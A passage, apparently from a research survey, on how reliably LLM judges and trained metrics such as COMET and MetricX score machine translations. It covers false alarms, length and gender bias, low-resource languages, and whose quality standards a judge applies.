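|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake (minor) | 0.926 | 0.910 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Synonym (minor) | 0.882 | 0.845 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Addition (critical) | 0.885 | 0.842 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
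| Omission (critical) | 0.870 | 0.830 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Altered meaning (critical) | 0.712 | 0.573 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Both metrics' scores change sharply when the meaning changes, but they score a critical omission about the same as a change of synonym. MetricX even penalizes a critical addition less than the synonym. Both metrics did better in Hindi, where every critical change scored worse than every minor one.

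These figures don't carry over directly to LLM judges. A prompt can tell an LLM judge to look for omissions, whereas COMET and MetricX can't be given such instructions, and GEMBA-MQM's worked examples include an omission. The WMT26 programme on Machine Translate lists a test of the asymmetry, *QEbreak*, by Maksim Silchenko. It is a pre-registered audit, so Silchenko committed to the comparisons before seeing the results. This matters with challenge sets because anyone who tries enough types of error on enough metrics will find a striking gap somewhere.

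### Errors that aren't there

*Die Apotheke hat sonntags geschlossen* means "The pharmacy is closed on Sundays". A judge that translates the German word by word may mark "is closed" as a mistranslation, because *hat geschlossen* looks like "has closed". It would then score this correct translation below the incorrect "The pharmacy has closed on Sundays".

How often judges report errors that aren't there depends heavily on the model. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 with the source recognised 94% of error-free translations as error-free, while Llama 2 70B recognised only 8%. But GPT-3.5 was lenient in general, and only 54% of the translations it passed were free of errors. Among newer models, DeepSeek-V3.2 reports far too many serious errors. Only 15% of the errors it called serious matched a serious error in the gold annotation, compared with over 60% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus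 4.6.

An unmatched mark may still be legitimate. Fewer than half of the third expert's marks matched those of the other experts, so a good share of apparent false alarms are ordinary disagreements about style and severity. Trained metrics can also mark harmless words. Judges that answer in free text sometimes raise a kind of false alarm that trained metrics don't, by quoting words that aren't in the translation.

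### Longer passages lose points

Small numbers of false alarms add up over a long text. Zhang and colleagues measured this in ten languages, using translations that they treated as error-free because human editors had corrected them. They scored the first segment of a document, then the first two together, and so on up to five. An error-free passage should lose no points as it gets longer, but between one segment and five, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro deducted a further 1.8 to 8.5 MQM points, depending on the language. AutoMQM with a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 deducted a further 1.7 to 5.3, and the trained metric MetricX-24 a further 1 to 2.

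That works out at a loss of between a quarter of a point and about two points for each added segment. Zhang and colleagues attribute all of it to errors the judges made up, but their experiment can't show that. Freitag and colleagues had professional English-to-German translations annotated, and these averaged 0.75 to 1.41 penalty points per segment. If the edited texts were no cleaner than that, human annotators would also deduct 3 to 5.6 points for four more segments. The edited texts are probably cleaner, and the largest losses exceed this range, so real errors can't explain the whole loss. How much they explain is unclear without human MQM scores for the same passages.

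Length can also make judges overlook errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Domhan and Zhu (2025) in which LLM judges found fewer errors in longer inputs and ranked systems less accurately. A judge may add a few false marks with every paragraph while also searching less thoroughly for real errors.

Judges may favor the shorter of two equally good translations, such as "Take one tablet every morning" over "Take one tablet each day in the morning". Zhang and colleagues had Gemini rephrase each translation five times, kept the shortest and longest versions, and checked them by hand. MetricX and CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 55% to 64% of cases on average, compared with 50% for an unbiased metric. They tested only trained metrics, so it is still unknown whether LLM judges do the same.

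Trained metrics can be trained to predict errors per unit of length, which is then multiplied by the length. This reduced the drift in MetricX for passages of more than three segments. Giving MetricX a reference also reduced the drift but did not remove it. With a prompted judge, dividing the penalty by length makes passages comparable but leaves the invented errors in the list. The simplest precaution is to compare systems only on the same passages, split at the same places.

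### Order and round numbers

When a judge sees two translations in one prompt, it might favour whichever comes first. Such a judge would prefer "Take one tablet every morning" to "Take one tablet each morning" in one order and reverse its verdict in the other. Popov and colleagues found no significant effect when they swapped the order for a judge that writes a separate error report on each translation, but a judge that only has to name a winner may be easier to sway. Counting how many verdicts change is a stricter test than comparing overall accuracy, which stays the same if swapping turns ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong ones right. Judges and metrics that see one translation at a time can't have this problem.

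Bunched scores are more typical of LLM judges. With the first GEMBA prompts, GPT-4 gave about half of all translations a score of 95, so "Take one tablet after meals" and the slightly awkward "Take one tablet after the meals" would probably get the same score. The model writes its score as text, and multiples of five are probably the most common numbers in the ratings it was trained on. Bunching makes it hard to set a cut-off, because raising the threshold from 95 to 96 sends every translation that scored 95 back for review.

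Averaging several runs or several models spreads the scores out. Calculating the score from a list of errors avoids the numbers that LLM judges overuse, but all translations with no listed errors still tie at zero. Trained metrics rarely produce ties, although earlier editions of the *MSLC* challenge set showed that some of them also return certain values suspiciously often.

### Distinctions the source never made

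English has one word for "you", while German makes the writer choose between the polite *Sie* and the familiar *du*. Suppose a pharmacy's letter to a customer has used *Sie* throughout, and the next English sentence is "Please bring your prescription":

- Right for this letter: *Bitte bringen Sie Ihr Rezept mit.*
- Wrong for this letter: *Bring bitte dein Rezept mit.*

A reference-free judge that sees only this sentence has no grounds for marking the second version. *Obligatory Slots*, a WMT26 paper by Thavarasa, Thevakumar and Sukumar in the Machine Translate listing, makes this point in its subtitle: without a reference, "Dropping a Distinction the Source Never Made Is Free". Better models won't fix this, because the information isn't in the source sentence. Human annotators and trained metrics have the same problem if they see only that sentence. Either a reference or the rest of the letter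 would supply the missing information.

Gender is the best-studied distinction of this kind. In German, "The pharmacist will call you" can become *Der Apotheker wird Sie anrufen* (a man) or *Die Apothekerin wird Sie anrufen* (a woman). Without further context, a fair judge would score them equally. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested trained metrics and GEMBA-prompted models on pairs like this. Masculine versions scored higher than feminine ones, and wordings that avoided gender scored lower than gendered ones.

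Even when the sentence itself made the person's gender clear, ten of eleven scorers listed in *Watching the Watchers* chose the wrong form more often for women than for men. The error rate for women was typically about 1.2 times the rate for men, and 1.8 times in the worst case. Average scores for correct translations about women and men differed by little more than 1%. A difference that small doesn't show up in a system ranking, but it decides the outcome when a developer uses the judge to choose between two otherwise identical translations.

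The likely cause is that masculine job titles are more common in these models' training text, so they look more normal. Human ratings may have the same slant, since many readers accept the masculine form as a neutral default.

A flawed challenge set can exaggerate a metric's apparent bias towards masculine forms. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examines the Icelandic part of GAMBIT+, a set by Filandrianos and colleagues that pairs translations supposed to differ only in the gender of an occupation. GAMBIT+ found a clear overall tendency to favour masculine forms. But its Icelandic pairs include a nonexistent word for a female writer, made-up words for a theatre prompter in both genders, and a single invented word for both versions of "nuclear power plant operator", with "(fem.)" added to one. A metric should mark down a made-up feminine noun, so a lower score for one isn't evidence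 of gender bias. The criticism concerns Icelandic, so the result may well hold for other languages, but someone who speaks each language has to check the pairs first.

At WMT26, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues presented a benchmark of gender bias across occupations. Occupations need to be examined separately because a judge could prefer a male engineer and a female nurse by the same margin and appear unbiased on average. *FairQE* (2026) proposes to reduce the bias with several cooperating model agents. A simpler method, for sources that leave the gender open, is to score the translation once with the masculine form and once with the feminine form, then average the scores. This works only if both forms are real words.

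## Do the judgements hold for languages with little training data?

Annotators qualified to check a judge's scores are easy to find for German but much harder to find for Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, or Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Norway, Sweden and Finland. A reliable judge would be most useful for such languages. But language models learn from text, and languages with few annotators usually have little digital text too, which is why researchers call them low-resource.

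### Small models on eight language pairs

Sindhujan and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on eight language pairs with few human ratings, without giving them reference translations. OpenChat 3.5 was the best of the four on every pair when prompted without examples. The table shows how closely its ranking of translations matched the ranking by three annotators' average DA score, measured by Spearman correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The last two columns show results for models fine-tuned on ratings from all eight pairs together.

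| Language pair | OpenChat, GEMBA prompt | OpenChat, guidelines in prompt | Best fine-tuned LLM | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Gujarati | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| English to Hindi | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| English to Marathi | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| English to Tamil | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| English to Telugu | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Estonian to English | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
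| Nepali to English | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Sinhala to English | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Changing the prompt made much less difference than fine-tuning. Adding three to seven rated examples helped on some language pairs and hurt on others. The examples raised OpenChat's correlation for Sinhala to 0.48 at best, but lowered it for Hindi no matter how many were used. With the GEMBA prompt, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had correlations close to zero on all five pairs from English.

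Judging was easier when the translation was in English. With the guidelines in the prompt, OpenChat's correlation averaged 0.52 for translations into English and 0.24 for translations out of it. The models work best in English, which probably explains part of the gap. But the trained metric CometKiwi shows a similar gap (0.78 against 0.55), so the test sets may also differ in difficulty. Telugu is hard for every model in the table, perhaps because its human scores are noisy or close together.

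Pooling the ratings helped the trained metric TransQuest most. Its correlation for Hindi was 0.12 after training on Hindi alone and 0.48 after training on all eight pairs. The LLM OpenChat depended less on the other languages, with correlations of 0.47 after training on Hindi alone and 0.46 after training on all eight pairs. A team with ratings in only one language may therefore do better to fine-tune an LLM, although TransQuest was ahead for Gujarati, Marathi and the three pairs into English even when trained on a single pair.

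The researchers also examined the 100 English to Tamil sentences on which OpenChat's score was furthest from the annotators'. Wrong terms made up 26.3% of the problems they found, names 16.8% and syntax 14.6%. They didn't examine sentences on which the scores were close, so wrong terms might be just as common there.

### What tokenisers do to a script

A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, which come from a fixed list that its developers derive from a large collection of text. Common English words are often a single token. The Tamil word for "pharmacy", மருந்தகம், consists of nine Unicode characters, each of which takes three bytes to store. A tokeniser with no Tamil in its list would split the word into 27 single bytes, and the model would have to identify the word from those bytes.

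Sindhujan and colleagues counted the tokens in 100 sentences per language pair. In the Indian languages, the LLMs split the text into far more tokens than words, while the token counts of the encoders behind TransQuest and CometKiwi were closer to the word counts. Estonian, which uses the Latin alphabet, had a smaller gap than the other low-resource languages and the best results. The researchers conclude that poor tokenisation is a likely reason for the LLMs' weak judgements.

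This evidence is only suggestive. Nepali, Hindi and Marathi share the Devanagari script, yet OpenChat did much better on Nepali to English than on English to Hindi or Marathi, so the direction of translation seems to matter more than the script. Chinese also had a high token count, yet LLM judges do well on Chinese to English. Models have usually seen little training text in the scripts that their tokenisers split badly, so the two causes are hard to separate. Manipuri would allow a cleaner test because people write it in both the Bengali and Meetei Mayek scripts, and researchers could have a judge score the same translations in each.

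Some trained metrics have a more serious problem because their tokenisers can drop unfamiliar characters or replace them with a single "unknown" token. If two translations differ only in those characters, the metric receives identical input and gives both the same score. An LLM that splits unfamiliar words into bytes can at least tell the two translations apart, because the splitting is inefficient but loses no information. Machine Translate's listing includes a WMT26 entry by Mishra, Sharma and Khetarpaul titled *Translation Metrics Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes*. It also includes a correction for script bias in COMET by Salvin and Hingmire, and *Which Metric for Which Script?*, a comparison of metrics and LLM judges for Indic languages by Huidrom and colleagues.

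### Do larger models close the gap?

The 2025 WMT campaign included much larger judges. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. The first had very good references and included English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic. The second had poorer references and consisted of English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters agreed with annotators on the ranking of systems much better in the second group, by 0.199 in Soft Pairwise Accuracy. GPT-4.1 agreed with them slightly better in the first group, by 0.030.

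Neither judge was given a reference, so reference quality can't have affected their scores directly, although Lavie and colleagues present these results as an effect of it. More likely, the small model is better at Russian, Chinese and German than at Icelandic or Estonian, while GPT-4.1 handles both groups adequately. The groups also differ in other ways, and the one with Icelandic and Estonian includes Japanese, which isn't a low-resource language.

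Large models still had trouble locating errors. The table compares two entries with a second human annotator. AIP prompted OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and GemSpanEval is a fine-tuned Gemma 3. The figures are F1 scores (in %) for the characters marked as errors, with half credit when the severity is wrong.

| Language pair | AIP | GemSpanEval | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 8.9 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
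| English to Czech | 9.9 | 10.1 | 18.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 9.0 | 4.1 | 36.9 |
| English to Icelandic | 14.6 | 22.3 | 38.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 8.7 | 6.5 | 57.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 4.6 | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| English to Maasai | 28.3 | 35.4 | 93.4 |

Both entries scored highest on Maasai, probably the language in the table least represented in their models' training data. Many Maasai translations were so bad that annotators marked the whole segment as an error, so a mark anywhere in such a segment counted as correct. The gap to the second annotator, about 3 points for Chinese and 58 for Maasai, is more informative. Lack of training data can't be the only cause of such gaps, since both entries also fell far behind the annotator on Ukrainian.

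Lavie and colleagues summarise SSA-MTE, a challenge set of nearly 12,800 human adequacy ratings for 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most of the automatic evaluators had a Spearman correlation below 0.4 with these ratings. For Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, correlations fell to about 0.1, which is little better than random ordering. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric entered, so training on ratings from other languages brought little benefit here.

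### The wrong dialect or script

Some systems in the 2025 campaign produced text that was fluent but not in the requested variety. They translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, into a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or into Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters. Annotators often gave such translations fewer than 10 points out of 100, which the organisers call catastrophic. (Whether standard Arabic deserves so low a score is a question of whose norms apply.) The table shows how well judges and metrics identified these translations, as F1 in %:

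| Judge or metric | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | 76 | 25 | 29 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| Sentinel, source only | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The high F1 scores for Egyptian Arabic are weak evidence that the judges work, because a sentinel that is not shown the translation scored 76%. If a share *p* of translations is catastrophic, a judge that flags every translation has a precision of *p* and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). An F1 of 76% corresponds to *p* = 0.61, so about three in five of the translations were catastrophic. DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model also scored 76%, no better than a judge that rejects everything, and Claude 4 scored only one point higher.

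The Serbian results are clearer because few translations were catastrophic. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 came fairly close to the second annotator, while the smaller GPT model behind GEMBA-v2 missed most of the problem. Even these figures overstate the judges' performance, because the organisers used the human scores to choose the best cut-off for each judge. A short program that checks which alphabet a text uses would catch the Serbian failures with less computation. Egyptian and standard Arabic share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the dialect.

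### Who can check the judge?

Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had native speakers of five languages rate 160 translations from English into each language. The annotators gave each translation an ESA score and a second score for how well it suited the audience and tone specified in an instruction. The table shows Pearson correlations between Gemini 3 Flash's scores and the human scores.

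| Target language | Judge, ESA score | xCOMET-XL, ESA score | chrF++, ESA score | Judge, audience and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Agreement was lower for Khmer and Javanese than for French, but the judge still beat both metrics in every language. Judging tone was harder than judging meaning. Khmer and Javanese have elaborate systems of polite speech, and one Khmer annotator gave a translation 100 for meaning but 50 for tone because it sounded too harsh. A more expensive judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro in thinking mode, had the same average correlation on the ESA score (0.80) and a slightly lower one on tone.

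Merx and colleagues consider the judge to agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other, since the original ESA study reported a correlation of 0.48 between annotators, but that study covered English to German. Without a second set of ratings for the Khmer translations, nobody can tell how close 0.73 is to the best possible result. A sample with many obvious failures would also raise the correlation. For example, the smallest translation model in Merx and colleagues' study sometimes wrote Indonesian when asked for Javanese.

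Garland and Berger had no ratings for Northern Sámi when they built their 2026 entry, and neither of them speaks the language. They assumed that half of their 2,000 Sámi test segments were correct and added random errors to the rest, such as deleted words, changed punctuation or inserted English. Even a judge with no competence in Sámi can detect inserted English or a misplaced full stop, so success on this set is weak evidence that a judge can detect real mistranslations.

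Garland and Berger also tried NorMistral, an open model developed for the languages of Norway, with prompts in Norwegian. Commercial models did better, but Garland and Berger had refined their prompt for those models and couldn't do the same in Norwegian, which they don't speak. They also couldn't tell whether a newer model would judge Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian better than GPT-5.4 did, so they submitted one version using each model. Tencent reprints only averages over eight language pairs, which don't show which model judged these three languages better.

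### Equal quality, unequal scores

A judge that ranks translations well within each language can still give equally good translations different scores in different languages. A trained metric can learn to do this from the ratings it is trained on. If most rated translations into a language are poor, the metric tends to give low scores to translations into that language, as Lavie and colleagues point out.

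The problem is hard to detect from human ratings, because annotators of different languages may also differ in strictness. *XQ-MEval* instead uses its planted errors, which native speakers filtered. It combines them to produce translations with known penalties in nine translation directions, so a German and a Tamil translation with the same penalty should get the same score. The nine metrics tested gave unequal scores to translations of equal quality, and averages over languages didn't match human judgement. The method assumes that equal penalties mean equal quality, which is only approximately true, since the same type of error can do more damage in one sentence than in another.

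An invented example shows how such a bias can reverse a ranking. Systems X and Y both translate into German and Tamil. The judge scores German accurately but deducts only half as much as it should in Tamil:

| | German | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, true quality | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Y, true quality | 84 | 70 | 77 |
| X, judge's score | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Y, judge's score | 84 | 85 | 84.5 |

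Y is better overall by two points, but the judge ranks X first because it shrinks Y's advantage in Tamil from 10 points to 5. The judge still ranks the systems correctly in each language, so reporting the languages separately would avoid the mistake. If the judge were simply lenient and added 20 points to every Tamil score, Y would keep its two-point lead. Leniency does distort the comparison when systems cover different languages, because it would raise the average of a system tested only in Tamil by the full 20 points.

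Translations of known quality make it possible to correct the scale. In the example, a perfect translation gets 100 in both languages, but one with a true quality of 60 gets 60 in German and 80 in Tamil. Doubling every deduction in Tamil turns the scores of 80 and 85 back into 60 and 70, which puts Y first again. This is a simplified version of the normalisation in *XQ-MEval*, which uses the dataset to align the distributions of a metric's scores across languages.

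Planted errors provide a scale for each language that doesn't depend on which systems take part. One could also standardise each language using the scores of the systems under test, much as WMT does for individual annotators. But if all the systems translate German almost equally well, dividing by their small standard deviation would make trivial differences look large.

Rescaling can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. If the judge deducts only 2 points in Tamil where it should deduct 40, rescaling would multiply every deduction by 20, and a random variation of 1 point between two runs would become a difference of 20.

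## Whose standards does a judge apply, and who counts as the expert?

The very low scores that annotators gave to standard Arabic in place of Egyptian Arabic reflect a decision to treat the wrong variety as a serious error. Many Egyptians read standard Arabic in newspapers and official notices, so the scores don't mean that they couldn't follow the text. A judge has to apply the same rule to agree with these annotators. Judges also acquire other standards that nobody wrote down.

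### How a standard gets into a judge

A language model learns conventions from its training text before anyone writes a prompt. Merx and colleagues found that models addressed strangers online with an informal pronoun in German but with formal verb forms in Japanese. The models were translating, but a judge built on one of them would probably apply the same conventions. It might mark the polite *Sie* as stiff in a reply to an online customer, even if the company's style guide requires it.

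The wording of the prompt also affects which standards a judge applies. Depending on how severity is defined, the penalty for the same three errors in the pharmacy notice ranges from 3 to 27 points. The score levels in *Contrastive ESA*, which WMT chose for its 2026 human ratings, depend partly on how much editing a text still needs. A translation at 85 or above needs minimal proofreading or none, one at 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, and one at 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision. A judge with these levels in its prompt scores as an editor would, but a tourist who only wants to know when the pharmacy closes may be satisfied with a sentence that an editor would rewrite.

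Worked examples show the model which errors to mark and how many. When Popov and colleagues used examples from WMT's annotators, who mark far fewer errors than the linguists, the model agreed less with the linguists.

Developers choose prompts and models by how well they agree with a particular set of ratings, which may come from only a few people. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, the 2022 MQM data came from seven translators for English to German, four for Chinese to English and four annotators for English to Russian. Researchers tested the first GEMBA prompts on these data and have compared many later judges on them, so the habits of these 15 people have influenced which judges look good.

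Researchers also decide whose ratings to keep. Song and colleagues excluded every Chinese-to-English segment rated by one professional who had marked far more errors than the others, which reduced the set from 377 segments to 220. This annotator became more consistent when comparing two translations side by side, so the extra marks probably weren't random. The exclusion may have removed a careless rater or merely a strict one, but either way the remaining gold annotation is more lenient.

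### Crowd workers and professionals

In WMT's first decade, the raters were the participants, mostly researchers who had entered translation systems. Organisers later added crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that crowd workers supplied about two thirds of some 730,000 judgements in 2019, and that slightly under half of the crowd workers' judgements came from people who had passed quality control. It also cites earlier research in which crowd workers accepted subtle errors more readily than professional translators did.

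Freitag and colleagues measured how much the choice of raters matters. They had crowd workers and professional translators score translations from the 2020 campaign on the same scale from 0 to 6. Another group of professionals annotated the same translations with MQM. The table shows where each group ranked the human translations among ten competitors (nine in WMT's own ranking for Chinese to English).

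| Human translation | WMT's own ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Only the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. In WMT's own ratings, one of the human translations from Chinese to English came last.

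The WMT column's Chinese to English raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a reference, while the professionals worked from the source, so either the raters' expertise or the text they compared against could explain differences in the rankings. Comparing the two groups that used the 0 to 6 scale is fairer, but part of the crowd's ranking could still be chance. Each segment had one crowd rating and three professional ones, and the crowd's averages for Chinese to English all lie between 4.83 and 5.11.

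Linguists reworded an existing German reference translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate, while professionals recognise that a free one is correct. But WMT's raters for this language pair were researchers and translators, and they ranked the paraphrase last, so a preference for literal wording is evidently not limited to crowd workers.

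The choice of raters also changed which automatic metrics looked best. When Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's ratings with MQM, the ranking of metrics changed completely. Most metrics agreed better with the professionals than with WMT's raters, which suggests that the older ratings were very noisy and also reflected a different idea of quality.

Professional annotators differ in how much weight they give to different kinds of error. Two of the six English-to-German MQM annotators deducted almost the same amount per segment, 1.79 and 1.76 points. The first deducted 0.82 for accuracy errors and 0.63 for errors outside accuracy and fluency, mainly in style and terminology. The second deducted 1.21 and 0.32 for the same categories. They worked on partly different documents, but each had about the same number of segments from every system. A judge tuned to the first annotator would penalise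 awkward wording much more than one tuned to the second.

Even the layout of the screen can affect how experts rank translations. In the *Contrastive ESA* experiments, professional translators rated ten English to Japanese translations, one of them by a human. The human translation came fifth when they saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. When it came fifth, its score was within about a point of third place, so the change may be chance. Still, it shows that a small difference can change how human translation ranks against machine translation.

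### Bilinguals, specialists, authors and readers

ESA also allows bilingual assessors with no training in translation, like those in the study by Popov and colleagues. Those assessors found fewer errors than the third linguist but were slightly more precise when they saw two translations at once, so they seem to have marked fewer errors rather than different ones. The comparison can't show that they were wrong to mark fewer, because the linguists' marks define what counts as an error.

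The best evidence on specialists and readers comes from Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*. They took statements of corporate philosophy from the annual reports of 33 Japanese companies and collected five English versions of each: the company's official translation, Google Translate's output, and three versions by ChatGPT. ChatGPT produced one version from a minimal prompt, one from specifications of the purpose, audience and tone, and one by editing the Google output under the same specifications.

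Two bilingual professionals marked errors in the English versions. A separate panel of 18 native English speakers ranked the versions by overall appeal, without seeing the Japanese. Seventeen of them had degrees in fields such as accounting or finance, so they resembled the investors the companies write for. COMETKiwi scored the versions with no information about their purpose.

| Version | Error score, two professionals (lower is better) | Readers' rank of five | COMETKiwi |
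|---|---|---|---|
| Google, edited by ChatGPT to specifications | 0.38 / 1.03 | 1 | 0.810 |
| ChatGPT with specifications | 0.70 / 1.29 | 2 | 0.821 |
| Official translation | highest of the five | 4 | 0.783 |
| Google Translate | 1.82 / 2.29 | 5 | 0.830 |

The professionals and the readers agreed on the best version. COMETKiwi gave its highest score to the Google output, which the readers ranked last, though not significantly below the official version. All five versions kept the overall meaning, so the differences were mostly in style. An LLM judge with the specifications in its prompt might have ranked the versions differently. The sample of professionals is very small. Only two of the 24 people recruited for the error annotation finished it, and one of them also sat on the readers' panel.

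The author's standard is harder to study. Authors know what they meant, but they may not know how the translation sounds in English. Each company had published its official translation, so it presumably found the text acceptable. All Nippon Airways kept the Japanese expression *waku waku* and explained that it means the joy of discovering the unknown. An annotator could mark the explanation as an addition, but the airline may have wanted foreign investors to learn the word.

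Readers are good judges of whether a translation suits them, but someone who knows both languages has to check its meaning. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, cite an estimate that 99.97% of the people who use machine translation aren't professional translators. They also cite research in which errors of fluency reduced users' trust more than errors of meaning did. An English speaker who reads a mistranslated "half past six" on a pharmacy door has no reason to complain until they find the door locked.

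### Equivalence, purpose and specifications

Translation scholars have long disagreed about what makes a translation good. Suppose two people ask for an English version of the German pharmacy notice. The pharmacist wants a sign for tourists, and a lawyer wants to know exactly what the notice said because a customer has complained. Here are two possible translations:

- "Closing early today: 5.30 p.m."
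- "The pharmacy closes today, by way of exception, at half past five."

In theories of equivalence, a translation's quality depends on how well it reproduces the meaning and value of the source. In the best-known version, from 1964, Eugene Nida distinguished formal equivalence, which preserves the structure of the source, from dynamic equivalence, which aims for a similar effect on the reader. The lawyer's version is closer to the German in form, while the pharmacist's is closer to what a British shopkeeper would write. Kayano and Sugawara describe word-overlap metrics such as BLEU as close to formal equivalence and metrics such as COMET as attempts at equivalence of meaning. Critics such as Mary Snell-Hornby object that equivalence is an imprecise concept and wrongly suggests that languages are symmetrical.

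Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer proposed skopos theory in 1984, taking the name from the Greek word for purpose. They define translation as an action with a goal, which determines how closely the translator should follow the source. A translation that is right for one client can therefore be wrong for another, so translators ask for a brief, which says what the translation is for, where it will appear and who will read it. Because a client's purpose could otherwise justify almost any distortion, Christiane Nord, who developed the idea of the brief, added a duty of loyalty to the author as well as to the client and the reader.

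Juliane House kept equivalence but defined it by function. Her assessment model compares the source and the translation on subject, the relation between writer and reader, medium and genre. Mismatches on these points count as errors, as do mistakes of meaning or grammar. She also distinguishes covert from overt translation. A covert translation, such as a sign or a business letter, should work like an original in the new language, so the translator adapts it to local habits. An overt translation, such as a political speech, remains recognizably a text from another culture, as its readers expect. In House's model, a text rewritten for a new purpose is a "version" rather than a translation, so she would allow the client less freedom than Reiss and Vermeer do.

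MQM, as Arle Lommel and colleagues first conceived it, is closer to skopos theory. According to Kayano and Sugawara, its founders held that a good translation is accurate and fluent enough for its audience and purpose and meets all other specifications the parties agreed on. Evaluators were supposed to choose error categories and weights for each project. WMT needed one set of weights for all its texts, so it fixed the weights and left out the agreed specifications.

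The international standard ISO 5060, *Translation services* (2024), defines evaluation as comparing a translation with its source and classifying errors according to specifications to reach a quality rating. It covers human translation, edited machine translation and raw machine output, but only when people do the evaluating. Its seven error categories, listed in Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*, include audience appropriateness, which is not a separate category in WMT's version of MQM. The standard also calls for evaluators who know the subject and both cultures. In *ISO 5060:2024*, Balbo presents the standard's emphasis on adaptable measures over rigid requirements as an advantage for translation companies and their clients.

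The weights that Kayano and Sugawara used show how much such a choice can matter. Following guidelines from the Japan Translation Federation, they gave accuracy errors a weight of 0.7, language errors 0.8 and style errors 1.5. They ignored severity because the texts contained no high-stakes content such as financial figures. Applied to the flawed pharmacy notice, these weights turn the result upside down:

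| Error | WMT's MQM | Weights for corporate statements |
|---|---|---|
| "half past six" (accuracy) | 5 | 0.7 |
| "close" (language) | 1 | 0.8 |
| "by way of exception" (style) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7 | 3.0 |

The wrong closing time becomes the least serious of the three errors. That ranking would be absurd for a shop sign but is defensible for a page that is meant to impress investors and has no numbers on it.

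Some disagreements are about ethics. Carpuat and colleagues describe one school that requires translators to always reproduce the precise meaning and form. Another requires them to serve the client, even if that means changing the text. A third sees translation as a way to challenge injustice, which can mean refusing the job. Suppose the source is a leaflet that insults a minority. One translator reproduces the insults, another softens them for a client, and a third refuses. A judge with an ordinary MQM prompt would give the highest score to the first and probably the lowest to the refusal. Its scores would therefore favour the first school, even though its prompt mentions only errors.

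### The argument from differing standards

These disagreements support a general argument against relying on one score:

1. Testing a judge against one group's ratings shows only how well it matches that group's standard.
2. Competent groups can reasonably want different things from a translation.
3. Their differences sometimes change which translation or system gets the higher score.
4. Anyone who reports a single score has therefore chosen between these standards, and people who see only the score can't tell that there was a choice.

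Suppose system X scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for tone, while system Y scores 80 for both. X wins by 84 to 80 if accuracy counts for 80% of the total, but Y wins by 80 to 75 if the two qualities count equally. They tie when accuracy counts for two thirds. A law firm that cares mostly about accuracy and an advertising agency that cares as much about tone could therefore agree on all four scores and still buy different systems.

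Testing a judge against one group's ratings shows only how well it matches that group's standard. The judge may match several groups equally well, as GEMBA-MQM did on the 2023 English to German systems, but researchers can establish this only by collecting ratings from each group.

Some disagreements between raters reflect reasonable differences, but many are simply mistakes. A crowd worker who accepts "half past six", for example, has missed an error. To tell the two apart, researchers can point out the disputed passage and ask the rater to score it again. A rater who overlooked the wrong hour will change the score, while one who prefers "Closing early today" to a literal sentence probably won't. None of the comparisons between crowd workers and professionals above included this step, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is a difference in values.

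### Agreement on severe errors

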